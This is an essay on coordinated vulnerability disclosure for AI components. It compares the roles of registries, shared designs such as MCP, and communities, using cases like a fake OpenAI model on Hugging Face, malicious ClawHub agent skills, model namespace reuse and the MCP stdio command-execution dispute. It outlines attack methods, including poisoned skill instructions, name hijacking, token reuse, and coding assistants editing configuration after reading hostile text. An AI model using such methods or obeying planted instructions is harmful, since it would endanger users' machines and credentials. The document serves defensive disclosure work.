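# Disclosing AI vulnerabilities when the affected party is a registry or a community

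## How coordinated disclosure works and why it needs a responsible party

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way to handle a newly found security hole in a computer system. The person who finds the hole privately tells those who can repair it, gives them time to do so, and tells the public once it is repaired or a deadline passes. Software companies, volunteer projects and several large AI developers work this way.

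Coordinated disclosure assumes, usually correctly, that someone made the vulnerable component, can change it, and will read the report. Many parts of AI systems have no such person. People upload trained models, datasets and small tools to public sites, and others copy and alter them. After a few rounds of copying, it is unclear who should receive the report.

### From discovery to publication

Much of the vocabulary of coordinated disclosure comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. In CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the finder is whoever identifies the vulnerability, and the vendor is whoever created or maintains the affected product. A deployer is anyone who must install the fix, such as a hospital's IT department. A coordinator is a third party who passes information between the others when they cannot manage alone. A vendor need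 not be a company or sell anything. Many open-source libraries have a single maintainer, who counts as the vendor according to the extracts from an earlier edition of the guide in HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

An ordinary case runs like this:

1. The finder, who may be a researcher, a user or nowadays an AI system, discovers a way to make a product break its own security rules.
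2. The finder reports it privately to the vendor, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.
3. The vendor confirms the problem and decides how urgent it is next to everything else in the queue.
4. The vendor writes and tests a repair, and the finder often checks that it works.
5. An authorised body gives the hole a CVE identifier, a public reference number.
6. Vendor and finder publish what they know, and deployers install the repair.

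The parties agree to an embargo, which keeps the details private from the initial report until publication. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know? The case is over when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". Publication matters as much as the patch, since deployers rarely install a patch they have not heard of.

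A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier lets a software maker, a hospital and a newspaper know that they are talking about the same vulnerability. Each numbering authority may issue identifiers only within an approved scope, such as one company's products. Scopes sometimes overlap, for instance when two suppliers use the same faulty library, so the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give a right of first refusal to the authority whose scope fits best, often the product's own supplier. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a body higher in the programme decides whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another authority to issue the identifier.

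A CVE number only identifies a vulnerability, though. The CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy, and a CVE record cannot be the first public notice of a vulnerability; it must point to another public page. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that acts as a numbering authority of last resort, warns that a request for an identifier does not make it the coordinator. The discoverer and the supplier remain responsible for coordination. Any other arrangement would be hard at present volumes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives 48,171 CVEs for 2025 and a forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

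AI companies may soon add to the flow of vulnerability reports. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which they could number vulnerabilities that they find in other people's products. Although the scheme is designed for discovery at machine speed, the companies would still have to start by notifying the supplier or maintainer before going public. If the supplier is not a numbering authority, they could assign the number themselves after 72 hours if no other authority had done so.

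The main alternative to CVD is full disclosure, which means publishing everything to everyone at once. Its supporters argue that users cannot protect themselves from vulnerabilities they don't know about, that vendors fix problems faster under public pressure, and that attackers may already know. Supporters of CVD reply that most users can do little without a patch, while a detailed write-up gives less skilled attackers an attack they could not have worked out themselves. Disclosure deadlines are a compromise between the two positions. Project Zero, a research team at Google, gives vendors 90 days before it publishes. CERT/CC has typically waited 45 days from its first attempt at contact when a vendor refuses to act or cannot be found. CERT/CC also acknowledges that embargoes leak more easily as they get longer and include more people, and that other people can find the same vulnerability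 independently. People now disagree about how long secrecy can still delay attackers.

### When there are many vendors, or none who answers

The two-party model of disclosure works poorly once several products share the same code. When FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, updated its guidelines, Security Magazine reported that earlier practice dealt with bilateral cases and was poorly suited to open-source development and long supply chains. Part of the difficulty is the number of conversations, since twenty parties who write to one another in pairs need 190.

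CERT/CC coordinates disclosure through a web platform called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), which puts everyone involved into one shared case. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* describes the process. A finder files a report, under a pseudonym if they like. If CERT/CC accepts the report, every participant it adds, including vendors, can read the original and join the discussion. If a vendor does not respond, CERT/CC can publish without it. CERT/CC assigns the CVE identifier itself when no affected vendor is a numbering authority or when the vendors' authority is unclear.

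Vultron is a more ambitious design for cases that no single platform hosts. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) gives each participant three interacting state machines, one for the report, one for the embargo and one for the case as a whole. A state machine lists the conditions something can be in and the permitted moves between them; an embargo, for instance, might go from proposed to active to finished. If every organisation tracked cases in the same way, their systems could exchange updates on a case's status. CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* still describes it as a research project that is "not yet ready for production use".

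Both designs help people who have already found one another, but in open source a private report often fails because there is no address to send it to. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, recommends that projects add a file called SECURITY.md with instructions for reporting a vulnerability. Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, cite a 2023 finding that only 7% of projects had one, a figure that may have risen since. They classified 521 public GitHub discussions about the file and found that 414 (79.5%) were requests to create it or reports that it was missing. Of those, 250 came through a bounty platform for open-source software.

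Maintainers have reasons for not running a private disclosure process. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* asks them to set up a response team, a way to receive reports, private patch development, a contact at a numbering authority and an embargo list, which is a lot of administrative work for an unpaid maintainer with a day job. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that many projects prefer to handle security issues publicly so that more people can review the problem and test the solution.

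### What counts as a vulnerability in AI

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "flaw", which also covers violations of safety and other policies, with or without an attacker. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to an honest patient has a flaw, but hardly a vulnerability. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. *FLARE-AI* defines "vulnerability" the same way as "hazard", and says that safety engineers use one term and security people the other. The CVE definition is more useful for disclosure, because the CVE Program uses it to decide what gets an identifier.

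The CVE Program's rules do not settle much about AI. They say nobody may accept or refuse a case solely because the product is an AI system. But when the programme's AI working group surveyed its members on specific cases, it got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025).

A registry is a public service where many authors publish components for others to download. Hugging Face is the best-known registry for AI models, and PyPI is the main one for Python packages. A registry's staff control what it distributes but wrote almost none of it. A community is a group that maintains or depends on a shared resource that has no single owner responsible for it. Its members may be able to repair the resource, but nobody can order them to.

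### An invented case: the model that runs a program

Suppose a small company releases an open-weight language model called Heron, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A stranger uploads a compressed version, Heron-fast, to a public model hub. The file format, like Python's pickle format, stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and those instructions can include arbitrary commands. The Heron-fast file contains a command that sends the user's saved passwords to a remote server as soon as the user opens the file with a popular loading library. By the time a finder notices the problem, a cloud company has already copied the file into its model catalogue.

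The uploader comes closest to the definition of a vendor, because they created the file and can delete or replace it. But the uploader may also be the attacker, in which case a private report gives them advance warning. A report may also reach an attacker who has taken over an honest person's account.

The company behind Heron has done nothing wrong and cannot change or remove a stranger's upload. It can warn its own users, publish digital fingerprints of the genuine files so people can check their copies, and ask the hub to act.

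The file format's designer can create a successor that holds only numbers and no commands. That would prevent another Heron-fast among people who switch, but it would do nothing about files already in circulation. The loading library's maintainers can do more, and sooner, by patching it to refuse to run embedded commands unless the user explicitly allows them. The patch will protect everyone who updates, whatever file they open, but it will also break some harmless old models, and their owners will complain.

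The hub can delete the file, block the account, put a warning on the page and search for similar uploads. It cannot delete copies from the laptops of people who downloaded Heron-fast last week. The cloud company can delete its mirror and write to the customers who used it, but somebody has to tell the company first, and deleting the file at the hub may not remove it from the mirror.

So only the library's maintainers can repair the cause, and only the hub can remove the file. The hub could act within the hour, but the maintainers may need weeks, and a frank notice from the hub before the repair is ready would show other attackers what still works.

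The CVE Program's rules do not identify a single party either. General-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, while a product that someone has modified to become malicious may. Heron-fast could therefore get a CVE number as a sabotaged version of Heron, but not as general-purpose malware labelled as a model. The library's default setting should count if it allows direct exploitation or would surprise users, though an authority may refuse if the behaviour is well documented and widely known. If the format can be used safely, each unsafe loader gets its own number; otherwise, a single number covers them all. A scanner at the hub that missed the file would normally get no number, because getting past an imperfect detector does not usually count as a vulnerability.

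One hostile file could therefore lead to no CVE identifier, one, or a dozen. The CVE Program knows that this area is unclear. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, its AI working group has drafted a playbook that covers faults of this kind, known as model deserialisation bugs. The group also stressed that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. In the Heron case, that suggests the problem lies in the loading library, whose maintainers may never have heard of Heron.

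### Who can repair, remove and warn

The same split of powers exists in other AI components, including protocols and agent skills, though not always along the same lines. A protocol is a shared set of rules for connecting programs, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard begun by Anthropic that connects AI models to outside tools and data. An agent skill is a small package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular task.

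| Component | Who can repair it | Who can remove it | Who can warn users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, which runs only on its developer's servers | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer | The developer, through customer accounts |
| Open weights | The developer, in a new release; anyone else, in their own copy | The hub, from its own pages; nobody, from other people's disks | The developer, the hub, authors of modified versions |
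| Dataset | Its curators, in a new version; models already trained on it stay as they are | Whoever hosts the files | The curators, the host, developers who trained on it |
| Library | Its maintainers | The package registry | The maintainers, the registry, publishers of security advisories |
| Protocol | The specification's maintainers, and each implementer in their own code | Nobody; implementers can only drop support | The specification's maintainers, implementers, a coordinator |
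| Agent skill | Its author | The registry that lists it; each user, locally | The registry, the developer of the agent that loads it |

Only the hosted model has one name in every column, and it is the case where a private report to a vendor works without much adjustment. People disagree about who should stand in for the vendor in the other cases.

One proposal is to make the registry the responsible party, because it can withdraw a component no matter who wrote it. Another is to give responsibility to whoever designed the shared format, protocol or library, since one change there can protect everybody who builds on it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, want a separate reporting system for AI flaws, which is also the idea behind FLARE-AI, a form that can send one report to several recipients. Others would rely on the AI companies' own bug bounties and red-teaming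 programmes (paid or invited attempts to make a system fail), because those companies have the staff and money to act. Advocates of openness would tell communities in public, because a group without an owner has no private inbox that reaches all its members. Defenders of the existing practice would keep embargoes and have coordinators share the work of finding and informing everyone affected.

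## The view that the registry should act as the vendor

People who want registries to act as vendors argue from cases like the invented Heron case, where the hub was the only useful contact for a finder who wanted to stop new infections that afternoon. An uploader may be anonymous, hostile or no longer active, but a registry has a name, a staff and usually a security contact. Its staff can block a file within hours, without writing a patch or persuading the author to act. Blocking it also protects everyone who would have downloaded the file later, including people who never read security notices, whereas a vendor's patch protects only those who install it.

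Deletion is the best-known of a registry's powers, but there are others:

- Quarantine stops downloads while the staff keep the files and investigate, so that they can reverse a mistake.
- Scanning checks uploads for known malware or suspicious code, on arrival or repeatedly afterwards.
- Reserving a deleted name stops a stranger from registering it and inheriting the old owner's users.
- A warning can go on the component's page, or by email to accounts that downloaded it.

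How far these powers can replace a vendor depends on what the finder has found. If an upload is malicious, its author won't want to fix it, and blocking it is most of the remedy. An honest upload with a security hole is harder to handle, because somebody must change the code and people may depend on it in the meantime. If the hole is in the registry's own software or rules, the registry is a vendor in the ordinary sense and owes its users a fix.

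### A fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), somebody had copied OpenAI's description of its genuine Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script appeared to load a model while a function disguised as a file-integrity check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows the attack ended by running a program that stole browser passwords, Discord sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, but on Linux and macOS it failed silently.

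The repository had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, and a better estimate could probably come only from Hugging Face's own logs.

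HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face and published a first warning the same day, while the page was still up. Silence would only have let more people run the script, since the attacker already knew everything and nobody had a patch to write. In an ordinary case, publishing that early would defeat the purpose of an embargo. Hugging Face had confirmed a breach of its terms of service and removed the repository by early the next morning, Pacific time, when HiddenLayer last revised its report.

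The registry removed the page less than a day after its discovery, without needing to find the uploader, which is about as well as the registry model can work. OpenAI, whose name the attacker used, did not control the page and could only have asked the registry to remove it.

The case also shows that a registry that answers reports quickly can still host an attack for as long as nobody reports it. Some of the suspicious accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. All six contained a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same address, so the trick had reached Hugging Face thirteen days before HiddenLayer's report.

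### Hundreds of hostile skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, is a harder test because the hostile uploads came in bulk. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people connect to their email, files and messaging accounts. According to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

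Most of the malicious skills contained no malware themselves. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the original audit by the security company that named the campaign, describes the usual method. The skill's documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section told the user to download a helper program from another site or paste a command into the terminal. The helper was the malware, which on macOS was a commercial password stealer.

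Antiy's timeline begins on 27 January 2026, when the first malicious skill appeared. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 more. Koi disclosed the malicious skills publicly on 1 February and gave ClawHub's security team a full list of them to remove. On 3 February, a GitHub security advisory announced that the skills had been removed by hand. Two days later, Antiy still found 60 malicious packages from a single uploader, with 14,285 downloads in total.

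So the operators took about two days to remove most of what Koi had reported, and they missed some. They were slower than Hugging Face was in May, though they had hundreds of items to deal with. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* reports that OpenClaw's developers admitted there were too many submissions to review in time.

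#### Why the counts differ

Other auditors reported very different totals for what looks like the same problem. Snyk (2026), which sells security tools for developers, announced prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. The research behind the announcement, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. Since 1,467 is 36.8% of 3,984, Snyk's two figures probably describe the same set of flagged skills, most of which were not confirmed as attacks. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, reported an even lower count.

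| Auditor | What the auditor counted | Malicious | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | Every skill then on ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 |
| Koi, 16 February | The same search, continued as ClawHub grew | 824 | More than 10,700 |
| Antiy, 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's upload history, including removed ones | 1,184 | The whole history |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Confirmed payloads in skills from several marketplaces | 76 | 3,984 |
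| *ClawdPwned* | Publicly available skills judged likely to be malicious | 49 | 2,556 |

The largest count, Antiy's 1,184 malicious packages, is historical, so it does not fall when ClawHub removes a skill. Two uploaders account for 1,067 of those packages, so the total reflects a few people's persistence more than the share of authors who are dishonest. Snyk published two days after the clean-up and also covered other marketplaces, which may explain part of the gap between its count and Koi's.

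The auditors also disagree about what to count. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, or about 530. TechInformed's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning for ClawHub Skills* mentions a separate Snyk finding of 283 skills with critical flaws that exposed credentials. A careless mistake in a skill can be enough to leak its user's password. The 76 need to be removed immediately, but many of the other skills need an author to fix them. A registry that treated every flagged skill as an attack would take down many that were written in good faith.

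#### How the operators answered

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for logged-in users to report a skill. Each user may have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hides a skill once three different users have reported it. This is quick and needs no staff, but somebody with three accounts could easily hide a competitor's skill. The likes on the fake OpenAI repository suggest that attackers can get hundreds of accounts. Antiy calls the new measures necessary but far from sufficient, and wants automated analysis backed by a dedicated response team.

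Automated scanning followed within days, as Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains the steps. ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of each new skill and looks for it in the database of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. If there is no match, ClawHub sends the whole package to VirusTotal, where an AI tool analyses what the code does. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign and blocks downloads of those judged malicious. It rescans every active skill daily in case a clean one has become malicious.

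OpenClaw marks suspicious skills, which fall between the two verdicts, with a warning but leaves them available "for transparency". It has also promised a formal process for security reports with set response times, which would be closer to what finders expect from a vendor. TechInformed reports that the maintainers say scanning is "not a silver bullet".

It is hard to tell how much the scanning helped. Koi's total more than doubled by 16 February, but ClawHub nearly quadrupled over the same period, and the later total includes the earlier finds. The technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which has the same figures as the Snyk researchers' study, adds that at least eight manually confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub at publication.

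### When the registry itself has the flaw

If the fault lies in a registry's own rules, there should be little argument that the registry must repair it. But other companies build products on top of registries, and they may be exposed to the same fault.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such a fault and called it Model Namespace Reuse. Hugging Face identifies each model by a label in the form Author/ModelName, and software can download the model using that label alone. When an author deleted their account, the author name became available again. An attacker could register it, upload a hostile model under the old model name, and wait for programs that still used the label to download it.

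A transfer of ownership made the problem harder to notice. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old label to the new one, so everything keeps working and nobody has a reason to update their code. If an attacker then registers the old author name and recreates the model, the redirect breaks and the attacker's version takes priority. Users may get that version without first seeing the error that a plain deletion would have caused.

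Unit 42 tested the attack on two commercial catalogues that offer models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed several models as verified for deployment although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with a hidden remote connection. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the limited-scope container that ran it. They used the same method in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint, which could be a first step into a customer's cloud account. They removed the back doors after both tests. They also found vulnerable references in Kaggle, another Google-owned catalogue, and in thousands of open-source projects.

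Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google, which received the report in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. In its account of the Azure test, Unit 42 reports the removal of its own back door but no comparable change by Microsoft. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study with data up to December 2025, still lists the reuse of deleted account names among Hugging Face's practices.

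Google's scan protects Google's customers, but Hugging Face could protect everyone who downloads models by name if it stopped letting strangers take over abandoned names. A ban on all reuse would gradually use up good names, but Gu and colleagues point to GitHub's compromise, which restricts reuse only for names that many people rely on. Until a registry does something similar, developers have to protect themselves. Unit 42 advises them to request an exact version of a model by its commit identifier, or to keep a checked copy on their own storage.

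Gu and colleagues found further flaws of this type in platforms that host AI apps, which are small web programs that let visitors use a model on the platform's servers. Hugging Face calls its apps Spaces. One attack exploits access tokens that outlive the account they came from:

1. The attacker guesses which account and app names an organisation will choose on Hugging Face, perhaps from its GitHub page.
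2. The attacker registers the account name, creates a private app there and obtains an access token that lasts 24 hours.
3. The attacker deletes the app and the account, but the token remains valid.
4. If the real organisation creates an app with the same full name before the token expires, the attacker can open it even if it is private.

The attacker can repeat the cycle to keep a fresh token. Guessing is often feasible, because 4,329 of the 8,462 organisations with apps on Hugging Face used the same name as an organisation on GitHub.

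Another flaw lets an attacker take over a deleted app's web address. Hugging Face turns the slash between an owner's name and an app's name into a hyphen, so user/space-name and user-space/name would both get the address user-space-name. While one of them exists, a newcomer gets a different address. Once somebody deletes it, an attacker can claim the old address, and any outside website that had embedded the deleted app will display the attacker's page instead. Gu and colleagues found 152 websites with embedded apps, nine of them open to this attack, and managed to contact eight. They observed 5,069 app deletions in 30 days. Deletion is the registry's standard remedy, but it makes this attack possible unless the registry also retires the address.

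The researchers privately reported several access-control flaws to Hugging Face, which fixed multiple issues and paid them $2,369 in bug bounties. This part of the process was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. The registry could respond this way because it owned the faulty code.

### Honest authors with no address

The same study shows how badly disclosure goes when thousands of strangers own the faulty code. Gu and colleagues collected data on 972,546 public apps: 938,602 from Hugging Face, 25,340 from Replicate and 8,604 from ModelScope. Where they could, they downloaded the source code and the container image, which is the packaged system an app runs in. Their program, Insightor, traced text typed by visitors and flagged a possible injection if that text could reach a function that runs system commands, since a visitor might then take control of the app. It used a similar method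 to find apps that wrote secret keys into their logs.

Insightor flagged 1,442 possible injections and 936 possible leaks of secrets into logs. The researchers checked samples by hand, using their own copies of the apps to avoid attacking anyone, and confirmed 83 of 300 injections and 94 of 500 leaks. If the samples are representative, about 400 of the flagged injections and 176 of the flagged leaks are real. Many false alarms came from apps that checked the visitor's input before using it or printed only the first few characters of a key. The researchers also found three injections and two leaks in 100 high-risk apps that Insightor had not flagged.

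Telling the owners took a lot of manual work. Microsoft, IBM and Replicate had security contacts for their own apps, and other owners had published an email address. When an owner had neither, the researchers asked for contact details in the app's public discussion forum and emailed the report once the owner replied. They sent 643 disclosure emails in total.

The forum message is a sensible compromise because it lets the public see that somebody wants to reach the owner, but not where the vulnerability is. However, it only works if the owner still reads the forum, and many small demonstrations probably have no such owner. A registry could do better, because it normally holds an email address for each account and could forward a private report without revealing the address. The registry would then be a coordinator, in CERT/CC's sense of the word, while the author remained the vendor.

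A registry can do more when a fix already exists. Gu and colleagues found 139,475 apps, about 14% of the total, that used versions of Gradio with known vulnerabilities that can let an attacker run code. Gradio is a toolkit for building an app's web page, and its developers had released newer versions. The count is based only on version numbers, so many of these apps may not be exploitable in practice. An outside finder won't write to that many owners, but the platforms can see which version each app uses and could warn all the owners.

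The researchers' disclosures to the platforms and to the app owners also conflicted. On Hugging Face, any user could read the logs of any public app, which made a secret in a log so dangerous. The researchers did not tell the app owners this because the platforms had not yet fixed it. An owner would therefore learn that an app wrote its key to a log, but not that strangers could read the log, and might reasonably have put off the repair. When a registry hosts other people's flawed software and is also the vendor responsible for its own flaws, an embargo for its benefit can weaken the warning its users receive.

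### Limits on what a registry can do

Hosts can object that they distribute other people's work and cannot answer for every upload. One platform has almost a million apps, and it would be unreasonable to ask its staff to guarantee them all. But the objection is weaker when the host has contributed to the danger. The 936 apps that Insightor flagged for leaking secrets had stored them according to the official instructions, and the platform left the logs open. Google's verification mark on Vertex AI gave customers a reason to trust a listing whose author had vanished, and it seems fair to expect more of a host that recommends a component than of one that only stores it.

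Hosts also do not always act on reports of malicious uploads. Gu and colleagues reported 27 apps with back doors to the platforms, which led to eight removals. According to their list, ten were gone by 14 January 2026, removed by either the platform or the developer. One of the others, published in March 2024, consisted of a single line that ran whatever code a visitor sent. Another user had already duplicated it. The platform's staff may have had doubts, since such an app could be a back door or a badly designed programming tool. A registry that decides such cases needs people who can examine them and a way for authors to appeal.

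More scanning would help, but attackers design their uploads to evade it. The fake OpenAI repository fetched its commands from another site, so the attacker could change the malware without touching the files on Hugging Face. The ClawHub attackers put their malware in password-protected archives that scanners could not open. In two other skills, Koi found a back door around line 180 of a program that otherwise seemed to work. Gu and colleagues identified 43 apps that mined cryptocurrency. Some gave the mining program an innocent name or ran it while the platform was still building the app. Scanning also misses accidental leaks. Hugging Face already scanned for exposed keys, but the researchers still found 2,934 different ones in source code there.

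Stricter scanners would catch more but also make more mistakes. If a platform had removed every app that Insightor flagged for injection, roughly seven in ten removals would have been wrong. Scanners are better used to flag items for human review, with automatic blocking for the clearest cases.

The remaining objection is that people who downloaded the component before its removal may never learn that anything happened if the page simply disappears. The finder often ends up telling them. HiddenLayer kept its advisory online after the takedown, with file fingerprints and network addresses that let people check their machines. It told anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it. Koi published the names of the malicious skills and built a tool that compares them with the skills a user has installed.

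Deletion can also remove evidence that investigators need. HiddenLayer connected the fake OpenAI repository to the six earlier ones through shared scripts and the accounts that had liked it. Antiy could count 1,184 malicious packages because ClawHub's history still contained them. OpenClaw leaves suspicious skills on display, which preserves some of this evidence but also lets people keep downloading them. Quarantine is usually better. The staff can block the file, keep a copy for investigators, and leave a page that gives the file's fingerprint, the dates when it was available and what to do after running it. They can also email the accounts that downloaded it. People who downloaded it without an account will have to find the page themselves, so the registry should keep the page at the original address.

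## The view that the author of the shared design should repair it

Blocking a component does not repair it, and if the same mistake appears in hundreds of legitimate projects, the registry would have to block them all or write to every author. These projects often share a protocol, a file format or a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that developers build on. People who want the designer of the shared part to act argue that one change to it reaches every project at its next update, even if the project's author never reads a security report, and that the finder would have to contact only the designer.

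The argument works only if the shared design is at fault. If each project misused a sound tool, changing the tool may achieve little and may break the projects that used it properly. The main question in a 2026 dispute over MCP was whether the fault lay in the shared design or in how projects used it.

### How MCP starts a local program

An AI application uses MCP to reach "servers", which are programs that offer it tools, such as a search of the user's files. Some servers run on remote machines. Others run on the same machine as the application, which usually launches them and exchanges messages with them through their standard input and output, a method called stdio.

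To do this, the application takes a command from a configuration value and passes it to the SDK, which starts the program. Cantina, a security company, quotes the official Python code, which passes the value directly to the function that starts a program, and reports that the TypeScript code follows the same model. Anyone who controls the value can therefore choose which command runs. The SDK starts the program before checking whether it is an MCP server, so a wrong command still runs, even though it produces an error message.

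This is not a problem when the developer writes the command into the application. But some applications accept the command from a web page that strangers can reach, and some AI coding assistants can edit the configuration file themselves after reading hostile text. In those cases, an outsider may be able to run commands on somebody else's machine.

### OX Security's disclosures

Dumbris's *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'* (2026) recounts that four researchers at the security company OX Security worked on the problem from November 2025 to April 2026. They contacted Anthropic on 7 January. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing security tool, quotes Anthropic's reply that stdio explicitly works this way and that "this design does represent a secure default". The quotation comes from OX's own paper. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose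 a command execution flaw* reports that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has explicitly put on the record.

After the first report, Anthropic changed its security guidance to recommend that developers use stdio adapters "with caution", but did not change the code. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* adds that the researchers told Anthropic that they intended to publish, and that Anthropic raised no objection. The researchers published on 15 April.

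By then they had made more than 30 separate disclosures to projects that build on MCP, and the work was slow. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* says the researchers reported the problem in LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, on 11 January. They tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, who did not acknowledge it directly until 18 March.

At publication, OX Security listed ten affected products with CVE identifiers. Three had patches, one had added a warning, and six had the status "reported". The company has since updated its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, which now lists twelve identifiers from its own work and five more for similar faults that other researchers had reported one at a time. The company still withholds the names of three affected products.

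Anthropic planned no repair, so an embargo for its benefit would have been pointless. An embargo could have helped the six unpatched products, because attackers could learn from the report what to look for in them. But users of those products could also learn from it how to protect themselves, for instance by keeping the services off the public internet or running them in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The researchers knew of no date by which everyone would be ready.

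#### How many systems are at risk

OX Security, which sells protection against the problem, estimated the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. flyingpenguin gives 73 million downloads for the official Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. The 150 million figure is therefore probably a sum of package downloads, which can count one installation twice because some packages bring in others, and automated builds download the same package repeatedly. A download count also cannot show whether an application lets outsiders choose the command.

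The researchers have better evidence that the danger is real. They ran commands on six live production platforms and got nine of eleven MCP registries to accept a harmless test server. But Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, is right that the headline overstates the technical finding. Some coverage went further. Dumbris writes that any process able to write to the stdio channel can inject commands, but in the code Cantina quotes, the command comes from the configuration.

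### The case for leaving the design alone

The simplest defence is that stdio exists to launch programs. FastMCP's maintainers told the researchers that it does so "by design, per the MCP specification". An SDK that didn't start the program its caller named would not serve its purpose. VentureBeat describes the strongest technical objection to filtering, which is that filtering would either break the connection method or move the hostile command one layer down.

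A second defence compares MCP servers with other software. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that ARMO, another security company, considers stdio no more dangerous than installing a package from npm, the main JavaScript registry. Developers install npm packages every day, and those packages can run code too. On this view, people should choose their MCP servers as carefully as their other dependencies.

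The comparison works for someone who adds a server to their own laptop, but not for a public website whose visitors can choose the command, since no sensible operator would let visitors install npm packages on the company's machines. Defenders of the design can accept this and still blame the website, because only the application can determine whether a value came from its developer, a trusted administrator or a stranger. LangChain, which publishes a widely used adapter for MCP, told the researchers that checking untrusted input is the application author's responsibility. Penligent similarly says the danger lies in the path from untrusted content to the function that starts a program.

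There is also a general argument for flexibility. As bdtechtalks explains it in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a universal standard should put few limits on what developers can run. But tens of thousands of developers must then each get the checks right, and many of them are not security engineers.

#### Would the proposed changes have worked?

flyingpenguin lists four changes that the researchers proposed and Anthropic declined:

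- The SDK would start only programs named in a manifest, a list prepared in advance.
- It would block high-risk commands by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using arguments that can change.
- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

Blocking some commands and permitting others would probably not stop attacks. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already permitted only certain commands and stripped out special characters, but the researchers got past both checks by using the options of a permitted command. OX Security concludes that improvised filters in applications cannot make up for the design. However, a filter in the SDK would have much the same weakness. Servers written in Python are normally started by running Python, so the filter would have to permit it, and Python will run whatever program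 it receives.

The dangerous-mode setting might make a developer stop and think, but it would not block anything. Because the SDK cannot distinguish text typed by the developer from text typed by a visitor, it would have to require the setting from everyone, and many developers would soon copy it from example code without reading it.

A manifest is more promising for websites, because the operator can list approved servers for visitors to choose from. On a personal machine, a user who adds a server would also have to add it to the manifest, so the manifest would differ little from today's configuration file.

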